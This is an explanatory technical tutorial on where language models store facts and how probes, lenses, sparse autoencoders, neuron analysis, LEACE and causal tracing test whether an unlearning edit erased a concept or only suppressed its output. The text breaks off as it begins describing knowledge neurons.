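# Finding where a neural network stores a concept, and checking whether an edit removed it

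## What it means to store, locate and remove a concept

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. During training it learns many facts. Researchers have tried to find out where in the network a given fact is stored, whether they can change it there, and how to check that a removed fact is gone. Removal matters because European data protection law gives people a right to have their personal data erased, authors have sued over copyrighted training text, and developers want to keep knowledge useful for weapons out of their models.

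To remove information from a database, one finds the row that holds it and deletes that row. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, explain that a trained model has no equivalent operation, because nobody can pick one self-contained piece of information out of its parameters.

### Weights, activations and the residual stream

A network's parameters, or weights, are the numbers it learns in training and keeps fixed in use. Its activations, or hidden states, are the numbers it computes for a particular input. An edit changes the weights, but someone inspecting a running model usually looks at its activations.

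In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) write the fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle as a triple of subject (Space Needle), relation (is in the city of) and object (Seattle). GPT reliably continues "The Space Needle is located in the city of" with "Seattle".

GPT is a transformer, the usual design for language models. It cuts the text into tokens (words or parts of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer an attention component and an MLP component compute something and add it to the vector that is already there:

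new hidden state = old hidden state + attention output + MLP output

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final token into a probability for every possible next token, and "Seattle" gets the highest probability.

The running vector at each token position is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel. It is the sum of the original token vector and everything that earlier layers have added, and it does no processing itself. Attention layers move information between positions. Each has several heads, and a head reads from the stream at one token and writes to the stream at another. This is how something computed at "Needle" can reach the end of the sentence, where the model has to produce the city. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, also called a feed-forward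 layer, works on each position separately.

Whatever a layer adds to the stream stays there unless a later layer removes it, so a trace of "Seattle" can remain in the activations after the last component that uses it. The stream also has no preferred coordinates. If we rotated it, and rotated every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, the model would behave exactly as before. It therefore makes little sense to ask which single entry of the vector holds "Seattle". A concept may instead correspond to a direction, meaning a particular combination of many entries.

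### The MLP layer as a key-value memory

Many searches for stored facts have concentrated on the MLP layers, which hold about two thirds of a transformer's parameters. Each consists of two matrices with a simple non-linear function between them. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed reading the pair as a memory. Leaving out constant terms, the layer computes

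FF(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V

where x is the incoming vector. Each row of K is a key, and the product of x with that key measures how well the input matches it. The function f, typically one that sets negative numbers to zero, turns the match into a coefficient. Each row of V is a value, and the output is the sum of all values, weighted by their coefficients. In the simplest case, one key would respond to the Space Needle and its value would push the stream towards "Seattle".

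To test how well this description fits real layers, Geva and colleagues sampled ten keys from each layer of a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. For each key, they collected the 25 text openings that triggered it most strongly and gave them to graduate students, who found at least one recurring pattern for each of the 160 keys. In the lower layers, the pattern was often superficial, such as openings that all end in the word "substitutes". In the upper layers, it was more often a topic, such as television shows.

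The evidence on values is weaker. The team used the model's output layer to convert each value vector into a ranking of words, then checked whether the top word was the one that followed the key's strongest trigger text. In the lower ten layers, it almost never was. In the higher layers, agreement rose to 3.5%, compared with 0.0004% for random guessing. That is far too high to be chance, but over 96% of the cells still had no match.

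Cells also act together. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 cells in a layer, and in at least about 68% of cases the layer's top word differed from the top word of every cell in it. The idea that each fact has its own cell therefore poorly describes the layer as a whole, even if a few cells come close to fitting it.

Meng and colleagues treat the second matrix, W, as a linear associative memory, in which a fact need not occupy a single cell. Many pairs of keys k and values v share the matrix, with Wk ≈ v for each pair. The key is now the whole pattern of activity inside the MLP layer when the model processes "Space Needle", and the value is the whole vector that the layer adds to the stream in response. In this interpretation, the facts are all stored in the same numbers. Changing one fact means finding a slightly different matrix that returns a new value for one key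 and disturbs the other pairs as little as possible.

### Editing, unlearning and the standard for absence

Editing changes a model's weights so that it gives a new answer in place of an old one, such as "Paris" instead of "Seattle" for the location of the Space Needle. Unlearning aims to make the model behave like, and ideally be, one that never learned certain data. It has no new answer to aim for, so it requires some account of what such a model would look like.

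*Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) gives the strict definition of unlearning. The forget set is the training data whose influence should be removed, and the retain set is the rest. The retrained reference is a model trained only on the retain set. Unlearning is exact if the procedure produces the same distribution over models as retraining would, and approximate if the two distributions are within a stated distance of each other. The definition compares distributions because training involves chance. Two runs on the same data end with different weights, so no single retrained model is the correct one.

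Without a reference model that never saw the forget set, it is easy to assume that an edited model has lost a concept when it is only declining to answer. The reference may still give partly correct answers, by inference or by luck. A model that refuses every question on the topic scores better on a simple test of forgetting, but it behaves less like the reference.

Retraining a large model is too expensive to do routinely, so benchmarks use a cheaper substitute. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) invented 200 authors, with 20 questions and answers about each, and fine-tuned existing models on them, which means training the models further on this small dataset. Because the authors are fictional, the models cannot have seen information about them before. Producing a reference therefore takes only a second fine-tuning run that leaves out the authors in the forget set. Maini and colleagues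 compared how strongly each unlearned model and the reference favoured true answers over false ones. Even when only two authors had to be forgotten, a statistical test could distinguish the results of each of the four unlearning methods they tried from the reference.

The standard works well for documents and less well for concepts. Yoon and colleagues ask whether "forget Stephen King" would cover his biography, his novels, quotations, or discussion of the film adaptations. Bogen and colleagues add that a model trained without a single copyrighted image of Spiderman might still produce something that looks like Spiderman, because models generalise beyond their training examples. In that case, even perfect retraining would not remove the concept. Yoon and colleagues would reserve the word "unlearning" for the removal of a precisely specified dataset. Much of the literature, including much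 of the work that uses the training objectives below, applies the word to nearly any attempt to make a model forget.

### Four unlearning objectives

Each of these objectives fine-tunes the existing weights using one term that drives forgetting on the forget set and another that protects performance on the retain set.

Gradient difference trains a model to predict the forget set badly and the retain set well. If L is the prediction error, it minimises −L(forget) + L(retain). Using only the first term is called gradient ascent, and that term has no lower bound because the error can grow indefinitely. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) found in *Negative Preference Optimization* that gradient ascent soon reduced a model's output to gibberish, which they call catastrophic collapse.

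Their remedy, negative preference optimisation (NPO), puts a floor under the loss. For each forget example it minimises

(2/β) · log(1 + (p/p₀)ᵝ)

where p is the probability that the model now gives the answer, p₀ is the probability it gave before unlearning, and β is a setting. At the start, when p equals p₀, the push is as strong as in gradient ascent. As p falls well below p₀, the loss approaches zero and the push fades.

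*Simplicity Prevails* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces SimNPO, which drops the comparison with p₀ and uses the answer's log-probability divided by its length. Fan and colleagues argue that NPO's updates are misdirected, because they keep lowering the probability of answers that the original model had barely memorised while thoroughly memorised ones still need more unlearning.

*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), along with a benchmark that measures hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. RMU acts on activations instead of output probabilities. At one chosen layer, it moves the activations for forget data towards a random vector and keeps those for retain data close to the original model's. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Huu-Tien, Pham and colleagues, 2024)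 showed that this lowers the model's confidence in its next token, which leads to wrong or nonsensical answers.

Some methods preserve the model's behavior on the retain set by penalizing the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the old and new models' predictions. KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and is zero when they are identical.

Gradient difference, NPO and SimNPO compute their losses from output probabilities, and RMU computes its loss from activations at a single layer. None of these losses measures whether the weights still encode the fact, so training can lower them by changing the weights in a way that stops the model from outputting the fact but leaves it stored.

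### Suppression and erasure

Suppression stops a model from expressing knowledge that it still encodes, while erasure removes the encoding. A model small enough to work through by hand shows how the two can produce the same outputs.

Suppose a lookup matrix turns the vector for "Space Needle" into the hidden state (2, 0). A readout vector (1, 0) then scores the answer "Seattle" by multiplying matching entries and adding the results, which gives 2 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 2. An edit can bring this score down to 0 either by setting the readout to (0, 0) or by changing the lookup matrix so that the hidden state becomes (0, 0).

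| Model | Hidden state | Readout | Score for "Seattle" | Score once the old readout is back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (2, 0) | (1, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| Readout changed | (2, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 2 |
| Lookup changed | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |

Both changed models score 0 and cannot be distinguished by any question about the Space Needle, but they differ internally. The model with the changed readout still has an intact hidden state, so restoring the readout brings the answer back without teaching the model anything about Seattle. The same repair does not bring the answer back in the model with the changed lookup.

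A full-size network is harder to work with because its hidden state has hundreds or thousands of entries, nobody knows beforehand which direction stands for "Seattle", and a concept can be only partly removed. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) distinguishes models that merely no longer produce the answer, models whose internal representation of it is weaker, and models with no trace of it in either outputs or representations. It places most gradient-based methods in the first group. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) conjectures that existing unlearning methods in general leave the knowledge in the hidden representations.

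Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, built this contrast into small but real language models. Kaleem taught them the birth cities of invented people, then applied NPO to some of these people while freezing all the lower layers. The activations in the frozen layers stayed identical to those of the model that had learned the facts, so whatever they encoded about the cities was still there. Kaleem then compared these suppressed models with a reference model that had never learned those cities, using AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen case from one group scores higher than a randomly chosen case from the other, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. When the models were scored on the accuracy of their answers, the AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.58, so an examiner who could only ask questions would have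 done little better than chance at telling them apart.

### Encoded, used or changeable

To find out more, one has to look inside, and then the word "where" needs care. A claim that a fact is localised in some part of a network can mean any of the following:

- The fact is encoded there: one can read the information out of that part, for example with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations.
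- The fact is used there: intervening on the activations of that part changes the model's answer.
- The fact is changeable there: altering the weights of that part changes the answer and leaves other knowledge alone.

Each claim needs its own kind of experiment, and the toy model shows why a positive result for one does not establish the others. When the readout is (0, 0), anyone can still read "Seattle" off the hidden state, but replacing that state with any other vector leaves the score at 0, so the fact is encoded there but not used. In the original model, changing the readout was enough to suppress the answer, even though the link between the Space Needle and Seattle was in the lookup matrix. Replacing the original hidden state would also have changed the score, but that state is only the lookup matrix's output for this input, so an effect there does not identify the weights responsible.

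In larger networks, two layers may each be able to supply "Seattle", so disabling one of them may change nothing. A failed intervention therefore doesn't prove that the layer lacks the fact. If a probe succeeds on fifty neurons, those fifty are enough for it to detect the concept, but another fifty might work equally well. Likewise, if an edit succeeds at one layer, we don't know whether that layer is special until someone tries an edit of equal size elsewhere. The residual stream has no preferred coordinates, so a concept that looks scattered across a thousand entries may lie along a single axis in another coordinate system.

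Meng and colleagues combined two of the three senses. They traced which activations mattered for a fact and found that the middle MLP layers were decisive as the model processed the last token of the subject. They then rewrote facts by changing weights in one of these layers, and took the success of the edits as evidence that the layers store the association. This inference assumes that the place where a fact is used is also the right place to change it, which neither experiment tests by itself.

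## Reading a concept out of the network with probes, lenses and sparse features

A researcher can show that part of a network encodes a fact by running the model as usual and looking at the numbers it computes. Several tools turn those numbers into something a person can read. Each tool assumes that the network stores a concept in a particular form, so it can miss a concept stored in another.

### Training and testing a linear probe

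Suppose we want to know whether a certain layer encodes the city where a landmark stands. We run the model on many sentences about landmarks, record the activation vector h at the last token of each landmark's name, and label every vector with the right city. Then we train a small classifier on these pairs. For a single city it has the form

p(Seattle | h) = σ(w · h + b)

where w is a learned vector, b is a learned number, and σ squeezes any score into the range from 0 to 1. Training changes only w and b and leaves the language model as it was. The vector w picks out a direction, and the further h extends along it, the more confident the probe is that the city is Seattle. Finally, we count how often the probe is right on vectors that it did not see in training.

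High accuracy on the training vectors is very little evidence that h encodes the concept. If h has d entries, a linear classifier can fit any yes-or-no labels on d + 1 vectors, unless the vectors all lie in one hyperplane. With 4,096 entries, we could label each of 4,097 landmarks "Seattle" or "not Seattle" by coin toss, and some probe would fit every label.

Testing on new sentences about the same landmarks does not solve the problem. The probe may detect the name "Space Needle" in the activation and return the city it learned to attach to that name during its own training. The link between the landmark and the city would then be in the probe, and might not be in the language model at all.

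Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe memorises. They trained probes to read parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from ELMo, an early language model. They also trained probes on a control task, in which each word in the vocabulary was given a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. ELMo cannot have learned these labels, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised them. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

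A linear probe and a small neural network read parts of speech from ELMo about equally well, but the neural network did much better on the control task, so its success was weaker evidence about ELMo. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on the second, but much less selective. Anyone who used accuracy alone to decide where parts of speech are encoded would have picked the first layer.

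For facts, a simpler safeguard is to train the probe on some landmarks and test it on others, so that memorising names doesn't help. The probe can still use hints in a name, for instance by guessing Paris whenever a landmark sounds French. Experiments on invented people avoid this if the experimenter assigns birth cities at random. Training the same kind of probe on a model that never learned the facts also shows how accurately the probe can guess from the names without the model's knowledge.

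### Information that the model encodes but does not use

A probe can pass all these controls and still read something that doesn't affect the model's answers, like the hidden state in the toy model whose readout was zero. Elazar and colleagues (2021) tested for this in *Amnesic Probing*, using properties such as part of speech in BERT, a language model that fills in missing words.

The method first trains a linear probe for the property and deletes the component of every activation that the probe relies on. It then trains a new probe on what remains and deletes that probe's component too, repeating until new probes do no better than always guessing the most common label. The researchers then run the rest of BERT on the altered activations and measure how much worse it predicts words. Because deleting many directions would harm any model, they also delete the same number of random directions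 for comparison.

A conventional probe's accuracy on a property did not predict how much BERT's performance dropped when that property was removed, so probe accuracy was a poor guide to which properties BERT needs.

The size of the damage is not an exact measure of how much BERT uses the property either. Deleting a direction also removes any other information that lies along it, which can make the damage larger than losing the property alone would. If BERT also encodes the property non-linearly, linear deletion may leave that encoding in place, and the damage would then be too small.

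### The logit lens, the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens

A probe needs labelled data and finds only the concept that someone chose in advance. Lenses avoid both limitations by treating an intermediate activation as if it were about to become an output and ranking every token in the model's vocabulary.

The logit lens simply skips the remaining layers:

logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(h))

Here W_U is the unembedding matrix, which normally turns the final residual stream into one score per token. The function norm rescales the vector as the model does before its output, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If "Seattle" tops the ranking at layer 20 of 32, the answer is readable 12 layers early. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) states the underlying assumption that the intermediate layer already stores a concept along the same direction as the output. This is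 often roughly true in late layers, because the remaining layers only add to a nearly finished vector, but in early layers the logit lens often produces nonsense.

The tuned lens, from Belrose and colleagues (2023), adds a correction for each layer ℓ:

tuned lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(A_ℓ · h + b_ℓ))

Training fits the matrix A_ℓ and the vector b_ℓ so that the readout matches the model's final prediction. The tuned lens is therefore a kind of probe whose labels are the model's own outputs, and like any probe it can pick up correlations. For example, if a prompt asks how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the model may compute "spider" before "eight". But training pushes the lens to predict "eight" as early as possible from any trace of the question, so "spider" may never appear in the readout. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace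 in Language Models*, found that the tuned lens does tend to skip to the final answer when a prompt involves unspoken intermediate steps.

Their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, replaces the trained correction with a measurement of cause and effect. If we nudge one entry of h at layer ℓ, every entry of the final residual stream shifts slightly. The Jacobian is the table of all these rates of change. Gurnee and colleagues average it over a thousand prompts:

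J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_ℓ(t), over prompts, positions t and positions t′ ≥ t

J-lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ · h))

Because t′ can be any later position, the lens ranks words the activation tends to make the model say at some point, not only the next word. Averaging over many prompts removes effects that depend on one particular context. If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, the formula reduces to the logit lens. The two lenses agree closely over the last several layers. In earlier layers, Gurnee and colleagues find the logit lens less reliable but still quite useful.

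In one experiment, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, to think about citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the top token in the J-lens across a range of layers was "orange", which isn't in the sentence. In another experiment, they asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. The lens ranked "Soccer" highly just before the model gave that answer. When the researchers swapped the lens direction for soccer with the one for rugby and left the rest of the activation unchanged, the model answered "Rugby".

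The J-lens can find concepts that the model is ready to express in words, but stored facts are harder to find. The lens has one direction per token, so a concept such as "prompt injection" appears only as two separate words, and a more abstract one may not appear at all. It also works only at certain depths. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, reports that the lens's readouts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 are most informative between about 38% and 92% of the way through the model. Gurnee and colleagues do not know whether the earlier layers lack content that the model could express in words or hold it in a form the lens cannot read.

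The lens also captures only a small part of what an activation contains. Gurnee and colleagues approximate each activation with a combination of a few lens directions, usually no more than 25, and call the space of such combinations the J-space. The J-space part never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the activations. They also recorded the model's internal vector for a concept just before it answered a request to talk about that concept, and split the vector into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part held 6–7% of the variance. When they used this part to swap one concept for another, the new concept entered the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the much larger remainder. An edit could therefore stop the lens from detecting a concept by changing that small part, while leaving most of the concept's representation as it was.

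In another test, Claude read identical passages after different questions. One passage required an adjective as its next word. When asked for the next word, Claude correctly supplied an adjective, but neither "adjective" nor "adj" appeared in the lens. The label appeared only when Claude was asked about the part of speech, even though it had used that information both times.

Recalling a simple fact also seems to bypass the J-space. Anthropic lists it, alongside fluent speech and correct grammar, among the things Claude can still do without using the J-space. So if "Seattle" disappears from the J-lens after an edit, that is weak evidence that the edit removed the fact.

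### Projecting the weights into the vocabulary

One can apply the same projection to weights. In the key-value account, each MLP neuron has a value vector v. Multiplying W_U by v gives every token a score, and the highest-scoring tokens are the ones the neuron promotes most. This requires no input text because v is a fixed part of the model.

Geva and colleagues used this projection when they checked top words and rarely found a match. In a later paper, *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (2022), Geva and other colleagues asked people to look for themes among the top 30 words instead of checking a single one. They found that many value vectors promote recognisable groups of related words. A neuron can thus push the model towards a topic even if its top-ranked word is uninformative.

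For a neuron in an early layer, the projection has the same flaw as the logit lens, because v may not yet point in the direction that represents its concept at the output. Replacing W_U with W_U · J_ℓ applies the Jacobian lens to the neuron. The resulting word list, even when clear, shows only what the neuron writes. Finding which inputs activate the neuron still requires examining its key or recording its activations on real text.

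### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Researchers who recorded neurons' activity often found that a single neuron responded to unrelated things. A well-known neuron in an image model fired for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Such neurons are called polysemantic. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) studied one possible cause, that a network may represent more concepts than it has neurons.

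For example, two neurons could represent three concepts as directions in the plane, each 120 degrees from the other two.

| Active concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To read out A, the next layer multiplies the two activations by A's direction (1, 0) and adds the results. This gives 1 when A is active and −0.5 when B or C is active. If the layer then sets negative numbers to zero, as many networks do, the interference disappears. The same procedure works for B and C. The method fails when all three concepts are active, because their vectors cancel out, so superposition suits concepts that rarely occur together. A space with hundreds of dimensions has room for far more directions that are almost perpendicular, so the interference can be much smaller than in this example.

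Neuron 1 is active for all three concepts, so you can't tell which one is present from that neuron alone. The concepts are still cleanly separated, but along directions that don't line up with individual neurons.

A sparse autoencoder tries to find those directions without labels. It is a second, smaller network that researchers train on the activations of the first:

f = g(W_enc · h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec · f + b_dec

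The vector f has more entries than h, often many times more, and g sets the weak entries of f to zero. Training makes the reconstruction ĥ as close as possible to h while keeping most entries of f at zero. Each entry of f is a feature, and the matching column of W_dec is its direction. In the example above, an ideal autoencoder would find three features even though h has only two entries. Someone still has to work out what each feature means, usually from the texts that activate it most.

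Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *The Knowledge Microscope*, compared features with neurons on factual questions in two versions of Gemma 2, an open language model from Google. They switched off the features or neurons that a fact activated strongly. In the version with 2 billion parameters, this reduced the probability of the right answer by 85% for features of the residual stream after the MLP layer and by 45% for neurons. They also asked another language model to predict when each feature or neuron would fire. The correlation between predicted and real activations averaged 0.63 for these features and 0.18 for neurons.

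Part of the gap in the first test arises because the features came from the residual stream, which after an MLP layer also contains the contributions of all earlier layers, while a neuron belongs to a single layer. Chen and colleagues made a fairer comparison with features extracted from the MLP activations themselves. For these features the probability fell by 0.73, still a much larger drop than for neurons.

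These features may not be the network's real units. Chen and colleagues saw features split into finer ones as they enlarged the dictionary, so the number of features that encode a fact depends partly on the researcher's settings. Autoencoders can also find readable features in networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, so a good interpretability score alone doesn't show that a feature belongs to a computation the network learned.

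The reconstruction error matters most when checking an edit. The autoencoder never reproduces h perfectly, and a trace of "Seattle" could lie in the part it leaves out. The edit may also move the fact to a direction that the old dictionary has no entry for. The feature for Seattle would then stay at zero while the model still encoded the city.

### The case for reading neurons directly

In late 2026 several researchers argued that interpretability researchers had given up on neurons too early. In October, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* reported preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, that treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate poles. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

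Neurons have two poles because, in many current models, a neuron's activation is the product of a gate and a second factor that can be positive or negative. When the gate is open, the neuron can either add its value vector to the residual stream or subtract it. These two effects can serve different purposes, so pooling positive and negative activations can mix the two.

Cammarata's 90% is far higher than the result of an automated project that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023, which found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata attributes much of the difference to better tools and newer models, and also argues that many neurons that appear to mix unrelated triggers are the result of gradual growth. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", later "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Its triggers look arbitrary to anyone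 who has not seen the "diy" stage. Cammarata offers the 90% only as a rough indication, because it depends on how many weak activations one counts and on what one accepts as a single job.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, ran more systematic tests in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026). They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many MLP blocks. When they set the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen blocks to zero, the prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. From the description alone, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would make the neuron fire. Even a vague description might pass that test, because it compares passages that make the neuron fire with random text. In a harder test, they switched a neuron off and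 replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from the description. This undid 73% of the damage that any such replacement could have undone.

Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. Earlier work by Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, also supports treating neurons as units. They found that explanations built from MLP neurons can be as sparse as those built from autoencoder features, and that about 100 neurons are enough to control whether a verb agrees with its subject.

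How sparse a model looks depends on what one counts. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) counted the neurons that had to stay on for each token in 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in error in each. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Tigges and colleagues had also left untouched the block that every token passes through. When inneratom-ai included that block, the Tigges rule kept about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. These counts don't test Cammarata's 90% figure, because each of the 286,000 neurons needed for a token could still have a single function. They do mean that a complete explanation of one prediction would be very long.

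In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic examined whether a fact can be found in particular neurons. They looked at both what makes each neuron fire and what it adds to the residual stream. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model.

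One example is a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. It fires when a text concerns John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords, and also when a text refers to the writer of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John". The triggers look unrelated without that shared effect, and an automatic description based on when the neuron fires did not mention the name.

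The neuron has one clear function, but more than one fact depends on it. Deleting it to make the model forget who wrote the fourth Gospel would also interfere with the model's recall of the password tool's name. Shone and Dunlap found that one usually has to change many neurons before the model gets a fact wrong, and that these neurons mostly represent concepts related to the fact. If this holds generally, a researcher can identify the pieces of a fact one neuron at a time but will not find a small group of neurons that holds only that fact.

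A trained probe is often more sensitive than readable neurons for detecting a known concept in an activation. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used individual neurons to flag harmful text. The neurons did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

### What a failed probe can prove

After an edit, the result of interest is usually that the probe no longer finds the concept. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023), short for least-squares concept erasure, proves the exact condition under which a linear probe fails. If the average activation is the same for every class of a concept, no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant predictor, which ignores the activation and always gives the same output. This holds for every convex loss, including the cross-entropy loss normally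 used to train probes.

The proof starts from the fact that, for a convex loss, the average loss over a class is at least as large as the loss at the class's average output. A linear predictor's average output over a class is its output at the class's average activation. If that average activation is the same vector μ for every class, the predictor can do no better than one that outputs the constant w · μ + b for every input.

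The converse also holds for cross-entropy. If the class averages differ, some linear predictor beats every constant one. To erase a concept from the reach of linear probes, one therefore has to make the averages equal. For a concept with two classes, LEACE does so with the formula

h′ = h − δ · (δᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)) / (δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ)

where δ is the difference between the two class averages, μ is the overall average, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, which records how their entries vary together. The formula moves every activation along the single direction δ until the averages coincide. Other corrections would also achieve this, but Belrose and colleagues proved that theirs changes the activations least on average. The repeated deletions in amnesic probing typically remove many more directions for the same purpose.

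The guarantee covers only linear readouts. Suppose the hidden state is a single number. For sentences about Seattle it is +1 half the time and −1 half the time, and for all other sentences it is 0. The average is 0 for both groups, so by the theorem a linear probe learns nothing from the number. A classifier that first squares the number gets 1 for Seattle sentences and 0 for all others, so it is always right.

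The model could perform an equivalent calculation with two neurons that set negative inputs to zero. If one receives h and the other receives −h, a later layer can add their outputs to get the absolute value of h. The next MLP layer can therefore still use a concept that no linear probe can detect at the current layer.

The same example shows that the theorem applies to loss, not accuracy. If Seattle accounts for half of the sentences, a constant guess is right 50% of the time. Predicting "Seattle" whenever h is above 0.5 correctly labels half of the Seattle sentences and all of the others, so this simple rule is right 75% of the time. Training with cross-entropy would not find the rule, because ignoring h minimises the loss. An auditor who reports only the accuracy of a trained probe could miss it.

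The guarantee also depends on the data. Suppose h is +1 in English sentences about Seattle and −1 in French ones. On an even mixture of the two languages, the averages match and a linear probe fails. On English text alone, the average for Seattle is 1, and the probe perfectly separates the Seattle sentences from the others. In a real experiment the averages come from a finite sample, so they will match only approximately even on new text of the same kind.

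Even if a probe fails at one layer and token position, the concept may still be present at another position, and an attention head can later copy it from there. For this reason, Belrose and colleagues also developed concept scrubbing, which applies the erasure at every layer as the model runs.

If a large neural network used as a probe fails to find a concept, it rules out more kinds of encoding than a linear probe can. But its successes are harder to interpret, because flexible probes are also better at memorising, as Hewitt and Liang's control tasks showed. A sufficiently powerful probe for a fact, such as the Space Needle's location, would almost never fail. The activation normally still identifies the Space Needle, because the model has just processed its name. A decoder trained on enough geography could therefore supply "Seattle" itself, even if the language model had never learned where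 the landmark is.

Interpreting a probe's accuracy on an edited model therefore requires a comparison with a model that never learned the fact. If the same type of probe, with the same training data and held-out entities, predicts the city more accurately from the edited model, that model still encodes something about the city. If the accuracies match, the edit has removed what that type of probe can detect in that layer and on that data, though the fact may remain in a form the probe cannot read.

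## Locating facts by swapping activations

A probe or a lens can read a fact from an activation that has no effect on the model's answer. To find which activations affect the answer, researchers change them while the model runs. They usually use activation patching, in which they run the model on two inputs, copy one component's activation from the first run into the second, and measure how the output changes.

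### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues traced facts to the middle MLP layers using a version of activation swapping called causal tracing. It runs the model three times on the same prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown".

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally and the researchers save every hidden state.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens before the first layer. The noise has three times the standard deviation of ordinary token vectors. The model loses much of the information about which landmark the prompt names, and "Seattle" becomes less likely.
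3. In the restored run, they add noise again but put back the clean hidden state at one token and one layer. The model then completes the computation without further interference.

The indirect effect of that hidden state is the probability that restoring it brings back:

indirect effect = P_restored(Seattle) − P_corrupted(Seattle)

Meng and colleagues measured this for 1,000 facts known to GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. On average, the noise reduced the probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring a single state had a large effect at the end of the prompt in the last layers, which is unsurprising because the model is about to produce its answer there. It also had a large effect at the last token of the subject in the middle layers, with a peak at layer 15, where one restored state raised the probability by an average of 8.7 percentage points.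 *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), which applies causal tracing to a newer type of model, expresses such effects as a share of the probability lost to the noise. On that scale, the GPT-2 XL peak is about 47%.

A hidden state at layer 15 contains everything earlier layers added to the residual stream, so the peak doesn't show which component caused it. Meng and colleagues therefore restored the outputs of MLP and attention layers separately. Restoring a single layer's output had almost no effect, so they restored ten consecutive layers at a time. At the last subject token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. The evidence for the middle MLP layers thus comes from blocks that span about a fifth of the network.

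They also restored a hidden state while holding the MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. States from the lowest layers lost their effect, while states from higher layers kept most of theirs. This difference between layers did not appear when they held the attention outputs fixed instead. A clean state in a low layer therefore seems to help mainly because the middle MLP layers then process it.

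Individual facts and models can depart from this pattern. When GPT-2 XL predicted the maker of Windows Media Player, the decisive token was "Windows", the first token in the name. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in models based on Qwen, early attention layers contribute more at the last subject token than MLP layers do.

If the noise is too weak, the clean and corrupted runs barely differ and there is little to restore, but strong noise can produce hidden states that never occur on real text. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) replaces the subject with another real one instead of adding noise, so both runs process natural sentences.

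### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, searched for facts at the level of single neurons. They gave BERT sentences such as "The capital of Ireland is ___" and scored each MLP neuron at the blank by its contribution to the right answer. The score comes from a method called integrated gradients:

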